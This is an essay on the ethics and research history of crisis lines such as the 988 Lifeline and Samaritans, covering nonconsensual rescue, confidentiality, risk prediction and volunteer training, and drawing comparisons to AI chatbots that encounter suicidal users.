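# Lessons from crisis line ethics for AI systems that handle distress

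## What a crisis line does and what its ethics are about

A crisis line is a service that people in distress can call, text or message to reach a trained volunteer or paid counselor. The first one in the United States opened in Los Angeles in September 1958, with one telephone line and a staff of five, according to *Choosing Death* (*Los Angeles Times*, 1991). The national line today is the 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centers that was called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline until 2022. It received about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and September 2025, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress.

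People who run crisis lines have to decide what to do when a caller may be about to die and refuses help, how to prepare the people who answer, and what may happen to the record of the conversation. Companies that make general-purpose AI chatbots such as ChatGPT now have to make the same decisions, because people also tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts.

### One contact from start to finish

Someone who dials 988 from a cell phone hears a recorded greeting that offers a choice of services, including lines for veterans and for Spanish speakers. If the caller wants the ordinary local service, the network uses the phone's approximate location to pick a nearby center. If nobody there answers within about two minutes, or about five for texts and chats, the contact moves to a national backup center. The counselor who answers says hello, gives a name and asks whether the caller is safe.

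After that, counselors mostly listen. They try to show that they have understood, which is harder in writing because there is no tone of voice. In Counseling Today's *Crisis counseling via text* (2021), a supervisor at Crisis Text Line, an American text-message service, describes teaching volunteers to name the feeling they hear. If a texter describes a frustrating quarrel, for example, the volunteer uses the word "frustrated" in the reply.

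The counselor also has to ask about suicide, whatever the caller came to talk about. The 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, a supplemental guide for its centers, recommends doing so within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages. Counselors must ask whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, which gives someone who is not ready to discuss tonight a way to begin. They must also find out whether the person has done anything to harm themselves today, because that determines whether it is safe to keep talking.

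If the person has had such thoughts, the counselor explores their desire to die, their intent, their capability (whether they could act on the thoughts) and their "buffers", meaning whatever holds them back, such as people they can turn to. The counselor then judges whether the caller is at imminent risk. The guide defines imminent risk as a belief, based on what the counselor has learned, that without action the person is likely to kill or seriously harm themselves "in the very near future", but it doesn't specify a number of hours.

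For most callers, the next step is a safety plan. The counselor and caller list, ideally in writing, the warning signs of a bad spell, ways for the caller to cope and distract themselves, friends and professionals to contact, and ways to make the surroundings safer. The counselor then ends the conversation and may offer to follow up.

In a few calls, the caller is at imminent risk or has already begun an attempt. The counselor must first try to agree with the caller on steps to keep them safe. This is called active engagement, and it might lead to a relative coming over or a visit from a mobile crisis team, mental health workers who travel to the person. If that fails, the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) directs the counselor to request emergency services "with or without" consent. A supervisor must be reachable at all hours, the center must confirm that responders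 made contact, and a supervisor reviews the decision, ideally within 72 hours. As of May 2024, according to the *988 Frequently Asked Questions* from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the line, under two percent of calls needed emergency services, usually with the caller's consent.

### Who answers, who pays, and what a line is not

The person who answers a crisis line is often a volunteer. Volunteers take calls at Samaritans, a charity with more than 200 branches and locations in the UK and Ireland. Crisis Text Line also connects people with volunteers, and tells them in *Reach a Crisis Counselor* that its counselors are not professionals and cannot give medical advice. As of 2021, these counselors had more than 30 hours of training, and licensed clinicians oversaw their work. Each center in the 988 network hires or recruits its own staff, who must pass the Lifeline's core online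 courses.

Crisis lines used to run on very little money. In 1991, the Los Angeles center had some 70 volunteers and a budget of $150,000 a year, about 60 percent of it from the county. The 988 Lifeline has far more money. SAMHSA (the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration) awarded $635.7 million to administer the network over the five years to September 2026, and about $506 million more to states and territories through two programs to build up local centers. States also appropriate their own money, and some charge a fee on phone bills. The nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health administers the network and will continue under a new five-year award of $255 million, as Open Minds reported in *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million To Vibrant Emotional Health* (2026).

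Crisis counseling differs from therapy. A therapist treats a known patient over time, follows a treatment plan and has legal duties to that patient, while a crisis counselor usually talks to a stranger once and has no file to consult. Some lines also decline to give any advice. Samaritans' *What to expect when you talk to us* tells callers that the volunteer's opinions are "not important" and that callers make their own decisions.

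A crisis line also differs from an emergency number. A 911 center sends ambulances, fire engines and police, while counselors at a 988 center talk with callers. They have no vehicles to send and don't know a caller's precise location. When they believe someone's life is in immediate danger, they have to call 911 like anybody else, and the dispatcher may then ask the phone carrier or internet provider to locate the person.

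### Four promises that are easy to confuse

People often describe crisis lines as "anonymous and confidential", a phrase that combines at least four separate promises a line might make. A caller can receive some of them without the others.

Anonymity concerns whether the line can learn who the caller is. Samaritans come close to offering it by phone, since their telephones have no caller display and callers need not give a name. The 988 Lifeline also lets people withhold their names, but its counselors see a phone number or, in a chat, an internet address. The Lifeline states in a privacy notice updated in August 2026 that "confidential" and "anonymous" do not mean the same thing.

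Confidentiality concerns who else may learn what a crisis line knows about a caller, and it always has exceptions. Samaritans may call an ambulance for an adult who can no longer make decisions about their own safety, and their safeguarding rules are stricter for anyone under 18. They can act only if they have information that identifies the person, so staying anonymous limits these exceptions in practice. The 988 Lifeline allows disclosure when someone is at imminent risk, when the law requires it or when the caller gives informed consent. It also lists more routine uses that callers may not expect. For example, centers in some states use personal details to bill public and private insurers.

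Consent to intervention means agreeing that somebody should come. The Lifeline's guide counts an emergency response as voluntary only if the person asked for it directly or agreed to it "without coercion". By that definition, a caller who says yes because the police are coming either way has not consented. The guide classes a response as involuntary both when the person refuses and when they are medically unable to answer, though the two cases look quite different ethically.

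Consent to secondary use means agreeing that the conversation may be used for purposes other than helping the person who had it. According to Samaritans' *Privacy statement*, staff and volunteers sometimes listen in on live calls for training, quality checks or research. The 988 Lifeline uses recordings and transcripts to improve its service, and shares records stripped of names, but not of zip codes, to study quality and trends. Lines tend to treat a very small action as consent to such uses. Under Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy*, starting a conversation counts as agreeing to the policy. In the 988 Lifeline's description of its text service, a person accepts the terms by texting the word "next". A person in acute distress may not take in much of what they are agreeing to at that moment. Someone might also welcome an ambulance but object to a researcher reading their messages, or the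 reverse, so agreeing to one is poor evidence of agreeing to the other.

### Why nobody can say who will die

Much of the argument over intervention exists because counselors cannot tell which callers are going to kill themselves. That is largely because few people die by suicide, even among those at high risk. Robert Litman, a co-founder of the Los Angeles center, said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quote him comparing suicide to a slot machine on which six sevens have to line up.

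Two years later, 96 or 97 of Litman's hundred people would still be alive. Some were never close to death and others lived because somebody helped in time, but we can't tell from the count alone how many were in each group. If the deaths were spread evenly over the two years, the chance that a given high-risk person would die on a given day would be between about one in 18,000 and one in 24,000. The figure for an actual caller must be higher, because deaths are not spread evenly and people are more likely to call on their worst days. Even so, a counselor judging a caller's risk tonight is trying to predict a very rare event.

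The Los Angeles staff compared the suicides that police reported with the calls they had received, and estimated that 1 to 2 percent of callers eventually died by suicide. This figure is closer to a guess than a measurement, because the line kept identities confidential and staff could not follow up with callers.

Statistical models have the same problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, covered models that predict suicide or self-harm leading to hospital treatment. The models flagged 45 to 82 percent of the people who went on to such an outcome (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 91 to 95 percent of those who did not (specificity). But only 6 to 17 percent of the people they flagged went on to the outcome, and the share fell to 0.1 percent in populations where the outcome is rare.

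The drop follows from Bayes' rule, under which

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often the model flags people who will have the outcome than people who will not. Suppose one person in 10,000 will have it, and a model catches half of those people while wrongly flagging 5 percent of everyone else, for a ratio of 10. Among a million people, it flags 50 of the 100 who are in danger and about 50,000 who are not. One flag in a thousand is right. Lowering the threshold to catch more of the hundred would normally add false positives as well.

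Unlike a model working from medical records, a crisis counselor can ask callers what they intend. A caller who says that they want to die, intend to do it tonight and have the means has given the counselor evidence that the model lacks, and if a caller has already begun an attempt, there is nothing to predict. Litman's figure therefore matters most for callers who sound desperate but do not say they intend to act. Saltz and Leibowicz add that risk can rise and fall within a single conversation, and that the strongest predictor is a past attempt, which a caller may not mention to a stranger. They also report that clinicians disagree about whether to sort people into risk levels at all. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts may be rated low risk and act on them soon afterward, while a person rated high may already be past the worst and then come to harm in the psychiatric system.

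### Three disputes, and what is different about a chatbot

The sharpest dispute is over nonconsensual dispatch, which the 988 Lifeline requires as a last resort and some critics want to end. Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line for transgender people, is one of those critics and explains its position in *The Problem With 988* (2024). A second dispute is over whether a few dozen hours of training prepare a volunteer to talk with a suicidal stranger, and which parts of that training help. The third, over records, became public when Crisis Text Line, under criticism, stopped sharing conversation data with the company Loris.ai. Popular Science covered the change in *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*.

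All three have close counterparts for chatbots, but the two kinds of service differ in ways that limit how far an answer can travel.

Crisis lines base some of their rules on the caller's choice to call, but most people who use a chatbot did not open it to get crisis help. The Lifeline's guide justifies asking everyone about suicide on the ground that they contacted a suicide prevention service. The 988 Lifeline (2024), in a statement defending its use of emergency services, argues that a person at risk who calls such a service appears to be ambivalent about dying. Neither argument applies to a student who was getting help with an essay and then mentioned wanting to be dead. Saltz and Leibowicz note that fear of involuntary hospitalization keeps some people from calling a crisis line, so some people may even have picked a chatbot because it is not one.

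Scale is another difference. The 988 Lifeline received about 673,000 contacts in September 2025, and a person handled each one that was answered. A single AI model talks with millions of people. Most of them are not in crisis, so the arithmetic above applies to any automatic alarm, and even a small rate of false positives could overwhelm human reviewers. A flaw in the model also recurs in every similar conversation, whereas a poor counselor affects only their own callers. But a company can correct the flaw everywhere at once, which no trainer of volunteers can do.

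Crisis lines and AI chatbots both keep records, and centers in the 988 network must hold theirs for at least three years. But a crisis line's record typically covers a conversation about a crisis, while a chatbot account can hold months of exchanges about work, health and family. That history might reveal a decline that no counselor could see, but it also means far more private information could be exposed. Saltz and Leibowicz describe users disclosing intimate things without clearly knowing how long companies keep them or whether they train models on them.

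A chatbot is usually a company's commercial product. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that goals such as prolonging a conversation or being liked by the user can conflict with the user's safety. Crisis lines are also under pressure, but it tends to make them limit contact, because listeners are scarce. In 1991, about a tenth of the calls to the Los Angeles center came from regular callers, and the center usually limited them to one ten-minute call a day.

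## Listening in confidence or sending rescue, 1953 to 2019

Chad Varah, an Anglican priest, founded the Samaritans in London in 1953, five years before the Los Angeles center opened. Both services aimed to prevent suicide, but they adopted opposite rules for callers who refused help. Varah's volunteers promised callers confidentiality and left every decision to them, including the decision to die. The Los Angeles staff accepted that they might have to trace a call and send help to someone who had not agreed to it, and most American lines eventually took the same approach.

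### The two rules

Varah recruited ordinary people to listen, a role he called befriending. The rule suited this role because a volunteer who has no power to send anyone can hear about a suicidal thought without having to intervene.

Samaritans still promise confidentiality, even after a caller's death, but the charity's public explanation, *Contact a Samaritan*, lists eight exceptions. Volunteers may pass on information with the caller's informed consent or if a court or the law requires it, and they may act on bomb warnings, terrorism and threats to life. They may contact other services about an identifiable child or an adult at risk of harm. Two exceptions cover callers who threaten volunteers and callers who deliberately keep others from getting through. If a caller plans to seriously injure someone else and Samaritans can identify who is involved, they contact the emergency services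 "with or without caller consent".

The remaining exception to confidentiality, calling an ambulance, matters most for a suicidal adult. It applies when a caller appears to be "incapable of making rational decisions". A caller who is confused or losing consciousness would presumably qualify, but one who calmly says they intend to die tonight might not, even though the same calm statement about killing a neighbor would bring the police.

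In the United States, Edwin Shneidman, a psychologist who had co-founded the Los Angeles center, later founded the American Association of Suicidology (AAS), which accredits crisis lines. Its standards required what it called active intervention. Counselors were to seek consent and try everything else first, but if that failed, they had to intervene without the caller's consent or even knowledge. The stated reason was that people in a suicidal crisis "do not think rationally". By August 2010, AAS had accredited 97 of the 147 centers in the national network, according to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010), which explains the network's own rule.

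The two rules are more alike than their reputations suggest, because both depend on whether the caller can decide rationally. Samaritans will override a caller who cannot, and AAS justified overriding suicidal callers in general by claiming that none of them can. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often people who want to die can still decide rationally, which is a factual question but a hard one to answer.

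The rest of the disagreement is about values. *Moral Dilemmas in Helpline Rescue Policies* (Mishara and Weisstub, 2024) contrasts the British and American rules and traces them to moralist, relativist and libertarian premises. Broadly, a moralist thinks suicide is wrong and that others should prevent it, a libertarian thinks people are entitled to choose it, and a relativist thinks the answer depends on the circumstances.

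Some services break the national pattern. Samaritans NYC, a hotline in New York, doesn't use caller ID or trace calls, and it sends police or an ambulance only with the caller's consent. LifeNet, another New York center, belonged to the national network and did send rescuers to callers who had not agreed. Sweden's only crisis helpline, founded by a nonprofit in 2012, also regards users as ultimately responsible for themselves, according to *Users' Perspectives on Crisis Helplines in Relation to Professional Mental Health Services*.

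### Reasons to intervene

John Draper, Brian Mishara and seven colleagues defend rescue in detail in their background paper to the Lifeline's policy. (Draper and four others published a version in a journal in 2015.) They argue that most suicidal people want both to die and to live, and that phoning a suicide prevention line to announce a suicide shows this ambivalence. They cite survivors who described changing their minds in the instant after acting, and an estimate that Americans make 28 suicide attempts for every death by suicide.

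The survivors' accounts are striking, but we never hear from the people who died, and they may have been less ambivalent. The ratio is even weaker evidence, because people also survive when an attempt fails by accident or someone interrupts it.

A related argument draws on what Shneidman called "cognitive constriction", a kind of tunnel vision in which a person in crisis can see only two possibilities, going on in pain or dying. If a caller in that state refuses help, the refusal may not be their considered view. Draper and his colleagues add that clinicians can treat this narrowing so that the person comes to see other options. But narrowed thinking comes in degrees, and some people who have it may still be competent to refuse an ambulance.

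Another argument for dispatch is that suicidal crises pass. If a wish to die will fade by morning, stopping someone tonight takes away some of their liberty for a short time and may give them decades of life, but if it won't fade, dispatch may only postpone the death. Crisis line calls provide some evidence that the wish can fade. In 2003 and 2004, researchers heard 33 callers who were in the middle of an attempt, and eight of them gave it up before the call ended. We don't know how those eight felt a week later. And because a conversation changed their minds, the figure supports patience on the phone at least as well as it supports sending the police.

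The Lifeline's committee also argued that a person who chooses to call a suicide prevention service has implicitly given it some responsibility for their safety. This depends on what callers expect, which the committee inferred from the service's stated mission. A caller who knows that the line can trace them and will send help has arguably accepted that possibility, but one who was counting on secrecy has not. In New York, where callers could choose between two kinds of line, the same reasoning would imply that people who picked the Samaritans had asked not to be rescued.

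The last argument, that suicide hurts other people, would apply even to a perfectly rational caller. Draper and his colleagues cite one estimate that each suicide hurts at least six others. They report that relatives of someone who died by suicide have twice the general population's risk of suicide, and that among adolescents and young adults, complicated grief after a friend's suicide is associated with a fivefold rate of suicidal thoughts. The death itself may not cause all of the extra risk, because families also share genes, homes and misfortunes. But some of the harm is surely real, and a rule based only on the caller's wishes gives it no weight.

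### Reasons to leave the decision with the caller

The case against sending rescue without a caller's consent begins with autonomy. On this view, adults are entitled to decide what happens to their own lives, even if a listener thinks the decision is terrible. Someone can accept everything above about ambivalence and still hold this view if they think some callers have made up their minds.

A separate objection to sending rescue is that a line deceives people if it invites them to speak in confidence and then sends officers to their door. It can avoid this by telling callers beforehand when it will break confidence, but that may put people off calling or lead them not to mention suicide.

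Nobody had the numbers needed to tell how much deterrence matters. Suppose that sending responders to 1,000 unwilling callers saves ten of them. If the practice also keeps 10,000 people from calling, and a call would have lowered each one's chance of dying by one in a thousand, it leads to as many deaths as it prevents. These figures are invented, and the real practice could prevent far more deaths than it leads to, or far fewer. But a line may be able to identify the people it saves by sending an ambulance, while it has no record of those who never called.

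Some evidence of this fear comes from the Lifeline's focus group of people who had survived suicide attempts. One participant complained that others "want to call the police right away" when the subject comes up. The Vera Institute of Justice, an American research and advocacy group, reports that distrust of the police extends to crisis lines that might call them. Another member of the focus group, however, said that most people who had received rescue services felt grateful afterward, whether or not they had wanted them. The focus group shows that both reactions occur, but it can't establish how common either is.

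When researchers followed up with suicidal callers to eight Lifeline centers, nearly 12 percent said without prompting that the call had kept them from killing or harming themselves. Of the 44 people who reported a life-saving effect, only two had received an emergency response. This is decent evidence that talking helps, at least in the callers' own view. It is harder to draw conclusions about the effects of dispatch, because counselors send responders on few calls, and people visited by police may be less willing to speak to a researcher later.

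Some counselors worried that dispatch would do harm, through forced hospitalization or violent policing. Research on hospitalization was mixed, and Draper and his colleagues advised counselors to set its possible effects aside when deciding whether to send rescue, partly because dispatch often does not lead to a hospital. At LifeNet, 31.6 percent of rescue calls between 1997 and 2004 ended without the caller being taken to one. I'm not convinced this helps their case, because callers can leave before responders arrive or persuade the officers that nothing is wrong, and then dispatch may do little good as well as little harm.

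They also argued that a counselor can judge a caller's risk of suicide more accurately than the chance that police will hurt that caller. That may be true of a single call, but a national network could count injuries across thousands of dispatches and give its counselors an injury rate.

Researchers could resolve much of this dispute by finding out how long suicidal crises last, what callers expect when they phone, how many people avoid calling because they fear the police, and whether callers who receive an unwanted ambulance live longer than similar callers who don't. No study could settle whether a clear-headed adult may refuse rescue, or how much a family's grief should count against that refusal.

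### How the Lifeline wrote its rule

The national network opened in January 2005 without a common rule on rescue, and its centers sent it at very different rates. In a sample of 42,242 calls from 2007, one center sent emergency services on 0.5 percent of its calls and another on 8.5 percent. Differences among callers may explain some of that seventeenfold gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

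More troubling evidence came from the study in which Mishara and his colleagues listened to 2,611 calls. They initially listed more than 180 attempts in progress but counted only the 33 that left no reasonable doubt. Centers sent emergency services in six of these cases, and eight callers changed their minds. In nine more, the caller refused help and the counselor appeared to accept the refusal. In the other ten, the counselor neither tried to stop the attempt nor sent anyone. One of those callers grew incoherent over an hour and seemed to lose consciousness, and the counselor told her to call back later and hung up.

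All of these centers held accreditation from AAS or an equivalent body, so a written duty to intervene had not been enough. The researchers soon faced the same dilemma. After hearing two calls that might have ended in death, they proposed to their ethics committee that they break their own promise of confidentiality and alert emergency services if a center did nothing.

A committee of researchers and crisis center directors drafted a common policy. A suicide attempt survivor who helped lead the work pressed for the policy to require the least invasive intervention. The committee approved the policy in January 2008, the network published it with its rationale in December 2010, and it became binding on centers on January 31, 2012.

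Whether the policy applied to a caller depended on the criteria for imminent risk in the network's risk assessment standards, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner and colleagues had published in 2007. They held that wanting to die is fairly common and does not by itself signal that someone is about to act. A caller could be considered at imminent risk if desire, intent and capability were all present. Buffers, or protective factors, might then make no difference, but they could determine whether the risk was imminent when desire came with only intent or only capability.

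The committee defined "imminent" by a "close temporal connection", a phrase borrowed from Australia's aviation safety authority, rather than by a number of hours. It gave the example of a woman who says she will end her life on her birthday later that week. She may be in no danger tonight but could still be at imminent risk. With such a flexible definition, two counselors could hear the same caller and classify her differently. The psychiatrist Robert Simon had objected in 2006 that no known risk factor predicts suicide over the short term. The committee kept the word "imminent" anyway, partly because police and hospitals already used it.

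Once a counselor judged that a caller was at imminent risk, the procedure ran roughly as follows:

1. The counselor began with active engagement. The policy contrasted this with "passive" listening that leaves callers to reach their own conclusions, which is close to what Samaritans aim for. The 988 Lifeline now uses the term for connecting with anyone who makes contact.
2. The counselor looked for the least invasive step that would keep the caller safe, which could be as small as a three-way call with the caller's therapist. A police visit was for cases where nothing milder would do.
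3. If an attempt had already begun, the counselor had to get medical help as soon as possible. They asked for consent where they could, but did not need it.
4. If no attempt had begun, the counselor could still start an "active rescue", the network's term for acting without the caller's cooperation. This required that the caller remain at imminent risk and be unwilling or unable to do what would keep them safe.

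The policy already required a supervisor to be reachable at all hours, though a cell phone was enough. A committee member suggested that supervisors approve every rescue in advance, but most members rejected this because it could waste time in an emergency. They recommended that supervisors instead review the decision afterward, checking that the counselor had recorded the signs of imminent risk and explained why gentler steps were unsuitable or why the caller had declined them.

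Centers also had to have a way to see the caller's number, so a caller could no longer keep rescuers away just by withholding a name. This was the policy's sharpest departure from the Samaritans' rule. Centers also had to try to confirm that responders had reached the caller, which only 54 percent did before the policy, and to follow up if responders had not.

The policy also covered calls from worried friends and relatives, who made up 8.3 percent of the 2007 sample. Counselors could send rescuers to the person at risk as a last resort. The argument that calling amounts to asking for rescue doesn't apply to these calls, since the person in danger did not make the call.

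The committee took up a revision in August 2020, according to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Standards, Training and Practices Committee Conference Call Meeting Minutes* (2020). In a 2022 statement, Vibrant Emotional Health kept the basic justification, again citing ambivalence and narrowed thinking, while acknowledging the "questionable efficacy" of a police response to suicide risk.

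### What counselors did with callers at imminent risk

*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) gives the best picture of the policy in use. Between February and September 2012, just after the policy became binding, counselors at eight centers filled in a four-page form after each call from someone they judged to be at imminent risk. The researchers did not define "imminent risk" for them, because they wanted to see how counselors applied the term. They collected 491 reports from 132 counselors, 57 volunteers and 75 paid staff.

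| Step reported by the counselor | Share of 491 calls |
|---|---|
| Caller agreed to act to reduce the risk, for example through a safety plan | 43.6% |
| Caller agreed to follow-up from the center | 28.9% |
| Caller agreed to involve another person | 25.5% |
| Caller agreed to emergency services | 19.1% |
| Center sent emergency services without consent | 24.6% |
| Center took a milder step without consent | 3.7% |

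The categories overlap because one call could involve several steps. Callers agreed to at least one step on 76.4 percent of calls. That figure includes people who agreed to emergency services, and 68 percent agreed to something less invasive. On 39.1 percent of calls, the counselor judged that the risk had fallen enough by the end that emergency services were not needed.

Emergency services went out on 213 calls in this sample, and on 121 of these (57 percent) the center sent them without the caller's consent. SAMHSA said in 2024 that emergency responses usually had the caller's consent. The difference is large, although SAMHSA was describing a later period and may have used different definitions.

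Counselors reported an attempt in progress on 99 calls. They sent emergency services without consent on 47 of them and with consent on 30, with one call counted in both groups. The other 74 nonconsensual dispatches, about three in five of all nonconsensual dispatches, were on calls where the counselor had not reported an attempt under way. Mishara and Weisstub analyze this situation, high risk before any attempt, separately, and it is where the two founding rules differ most. The counselor is acting on a prediction. That prediction had some basis, since 92 percent of callers in the whole sample had expressed an intent to die, but some of the 74 would probably have survived the night without help.

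Gould and colleagues found that 76.8 percent of calls with an attempt in progress led to an emergency response, compared with 37.9 percent in their study from before the policy. The policy may well have caused much of that rise, but the two groups differ somewhat. The earlier figure covered suicidal callers who had taken some action to kill themselves just before calling, while the later one covered only those whom a counselor had also judged to be at imminent risk. The later figure could therefore have excluded callers whose attempts seemed less dangerous.

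Counselors took some step without consent on 18.2 percent of calls where the caller was engaged with them and on 53.7 percent where the caller was not. Good listening may have made such steps unnecessary, but callers in the worst danger may also have been the hardest to engage, and a study of this kind cannot separate the two explanations. Counselors also often acted on little information, and on nearly 40 percent of calls they did not know whether the caller had attempted suicide before.

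None of this shows whether dispatch saved lives. The counselors who chose the intervention also described the danger, and nobody followed the callers afterward. Gould and colleagues say they could not tell whether counselors had judged the risk correctly or picked the best response. A caller who was alive the next day might have been saved by the ambulance or might have lived anyway. Even with follow-up, an effect would have been hard to detect in a sample this size. If unwanted dispatch kept one in fifty of the 121 people from dying that day, that would be two or three lives.

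Other research on crisis lines has similar problems. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 646 calls to the veterans' line in which 84 percent ended favorably, meaning that the counselor resolved the problem during the call or referred the caller to local care. The reviewers rated that study at high risk of bias.

Since centers differed so much in how often they sent responders, researchers could in principle compare later deaths among the centers' callers. But they would have to link callers to death records, and crisis lines often don't know who their callers are. Gould and colleagues could not tell whether two of their reports were about the same person.

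The outcome depended partly on who answered. Volunteers took a step without consent on 42.7 percent of their calls and paid staff on 23.7 percent, and the odds were 2.3 times as high for volunteers. Training in suicide intervention made no detectable difference, perhaps because nearly every counselor had some. Practice is a plausible explanation, since volunteers averaged 6.6 hours a week on the phones and paid staff 28.5, but weekly hours and paid status were too closely linked to separate their effects. The study also could not show whether the volunteers were too quick to send the police or the paid staff too slow.

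## What training changes in crisis volunteers, 2002 to 2016

The 2012 call reports showed no detectable effect of training, but counselors wrote those reports about their own calls. Researchers who listened to the calls learned much more about what training changes.

### What volunteers learn

Lines for Life (2026), an Oregon nonprofit whose call center answered nearly 168,000 contacts in 2024, asks new volunteers for more than 30 hours of online study and five class sessions totaling about 25 hours. The schedule it issued in December 2025 also listed six hours of listening shifts. In New Zealand, Lifeline Aotearoa trains volunteers for two weeks in six modules, starting with how to connect with a caller, and then gives them a separate two-day course on suicide. Text lines train many more people. Crisis Text Line and its partners in Canada, the UK and Ireland have trained more than 100,000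 volunteers since 2013, according to Crisis Text Line's *The impact of online crisis volunteers* (2024).

Much of the practice is role play, in which a fellow trainee or an instructor plays the caller, though researchers have begun to use AI-simulated callers too. In a study of European telephone services that used an actor as the caller, volunteers who had taken a listening course listened better than people still on the waiting list for it. A short course can therefore teach the skill, but this result doesn't show whether volunteers go on to use it with real callers.

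Trainees also have to learn to ask strangers whether they are thinking of killing themselves. Many people worry that asking will give someone the idea. Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues (2007), in *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers*, call this a misconception and cite a randomized trial with young people, some of them depressed or with a past attempt, in which questions about suicide did not distress them or make them more suicidal.

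The same paper sets out the Lifeline's risk assessment standards. Joiner and his colleagues planned to recommend that counselors ask at least three opening questions, about current suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts in the past two months and past suicide attempts. They also suggested asking callers to rate their own risk, because people sometimes judge this better than clinicians do. They acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the framework as a whole.

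### What the monitors heard

The Lifeline wrote those standards because of what researchers had heard on calls. Brian Mishara's team used silent monitoring to study its 2,611 calls, which came from an American network called 1-800-SUICIDE. A trained observer listened to each call live, without speaking, and rated what the counselor did and how the caller changed. *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), one of the team's two papers on those calls, compared practice at 14 centers with models of good intervention taken from the literature and from surveys of centers. The centers varied greatly in what they did and how well they did it, and their counselors did not systematically assess suicide risk.

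Joiner and colleagues give figures for 1,431 of the calls. In 723 of these, about half, the counselor never asked about suicide. The subject did come up in 474 calls, because the counselor asked or the caller mentioned it, but in 46 percent of those the counselor did not ask about means. In 159 calls, the counselor knew that the caller was considering suicide and had chosen a method, but the counselor asked whether an attempt was under way in only 30 of them.

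Some of the 723 callers may have had problems so remote from suicide that asking about it seemed absurd, but counselors are not very good at identifying such callers. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007) covers 1,617 people whom eight centers had classed as in crisis but not suicidal, and researchers later interviewed 801 of them. According to Joiner and colleagues, 52 of the 801 said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 of those said they had told the counselor. A few of the 27 may have misremembered. Still, these callers were more distressed than the others, and the centers had not assessed their risk.

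Volunteers are not unusual in this. Joiner and his colleagues point to research that found similar omissions among mental health professionals and family doctors.

The centers had procedures, but their counselors were not following them. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline later interviewed the directors of all 130 centers then in its network, between November 2007 and March 2008. Ninety-nine percent of centers reported that they sent rescue to unwilling callers at imminent risk. Yet in 19 of the 33 attempts that Mishara's team had heard, the caller did not abandon the attempt and no help appeared to be coming. The interviews covered more centers and took place about four years after the monitoring, so practice may have improved in between. But only 36 percent of the centers monitored their counselors for quality, and AAS did not spot-check a center after accrediting it. Most directors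 probably believed what they said but had no good way to check it.

An AI company can be in the same position. Its written policy on suicidal users is good evidence of what the company wants its chatbot to do, but much weaker evidence of what the chatbot does in the fortieth message of a real conversation. Test conversations, like role play, help only as far as they resemble real ones. The obvious remedy is to review real conversations, but as crisis lines know well, that means letting a stranger listen to something a person said in confidence.

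In their other 2007 paper, Mishara's team also found that empathy, respect and collaborative problem solving (working out the next steps together with the caller) were associated with better outcomes by the end of the call, while active listening by itself was not. This weakens the case for courses that spend most of their time on reflecting feelings back. Listening may still help, because nearly every counselor may do enough of it that the differences no longer matter. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since it is easier to be warm toward a caller who is ready to make a plan.

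A typical call seems more likely to help someone work out what to do next than to remove the wish to die. By the end, 52.3 percent of callers were less confused about what to do next, 48.7 percent were less helpless and 40 percent were more hopeful. Suicidal urgency changed less. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* cites a finding by Mishara and colleagues that urgency fell for 16 percent of callers, stayed the same for 76 percent and rose for 8 percent. *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles With Suicidal Callers*, an earlier study by Mishara and Daigle of 617 calls to two centers, reported that urgency fell on 27 percent of calls and depressed mood eased on 14 percent.

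### A randomized trial of a two-day course

Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) is a two-day workshop that teaches people to notice hints that someone may be considering suicide, ask about them, explore the person's reasons for living and dying, and agree on a safety plan. It relies heavily on role play. *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training* (2013), by Madelyn Gould and colleagues, reports what happened when the Lifeline introduced it.

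The researchers randomly assigned 17 centers to start the ASIST course in one of three periods, so that centers still waiting could serve as a comparison. Each center sent two staff members to a five-day program for trainers, and the pair then taught the two-day course to counselors at their own center. During 2008 and 2009, monitors rated 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people without knowing which center had answered or whether the counselor had taken the course.

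Callers who spoke with ASIST-trained counselors were more likely to sound less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of the call. The counselors' behavior changed rather little, with significant effects on 6 of 23 behaviors, according to a Penn State review of the program.

| More common after ASIST | No more common after ASIST |
|---|---|
| Connecting a caller's hints to suicide | Asking about current suicide plans |
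| Exploring reasons for living | Asking about preparations |
| Exploring ambivalence about dying | Asking about intent to die |
| Looking for friends or relatives who could help | Asking about past suicidal thoughts or attempts |

Monitors also did not rate the trained counselors as more empathic and respectful overall, or their interventions as more effective.

The right-hand column closely matches what Mishara's team had found missing. The omission of intent is particularly unfortunate. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) followed suicidal callers for about three weeks and found that the strength of their intent to die at the end of the call was the only measure that independently predicted whether they were suicidal later. Many centers' own assessment forms left out intent when the Lifeline showed directors its draft standards in 2006.

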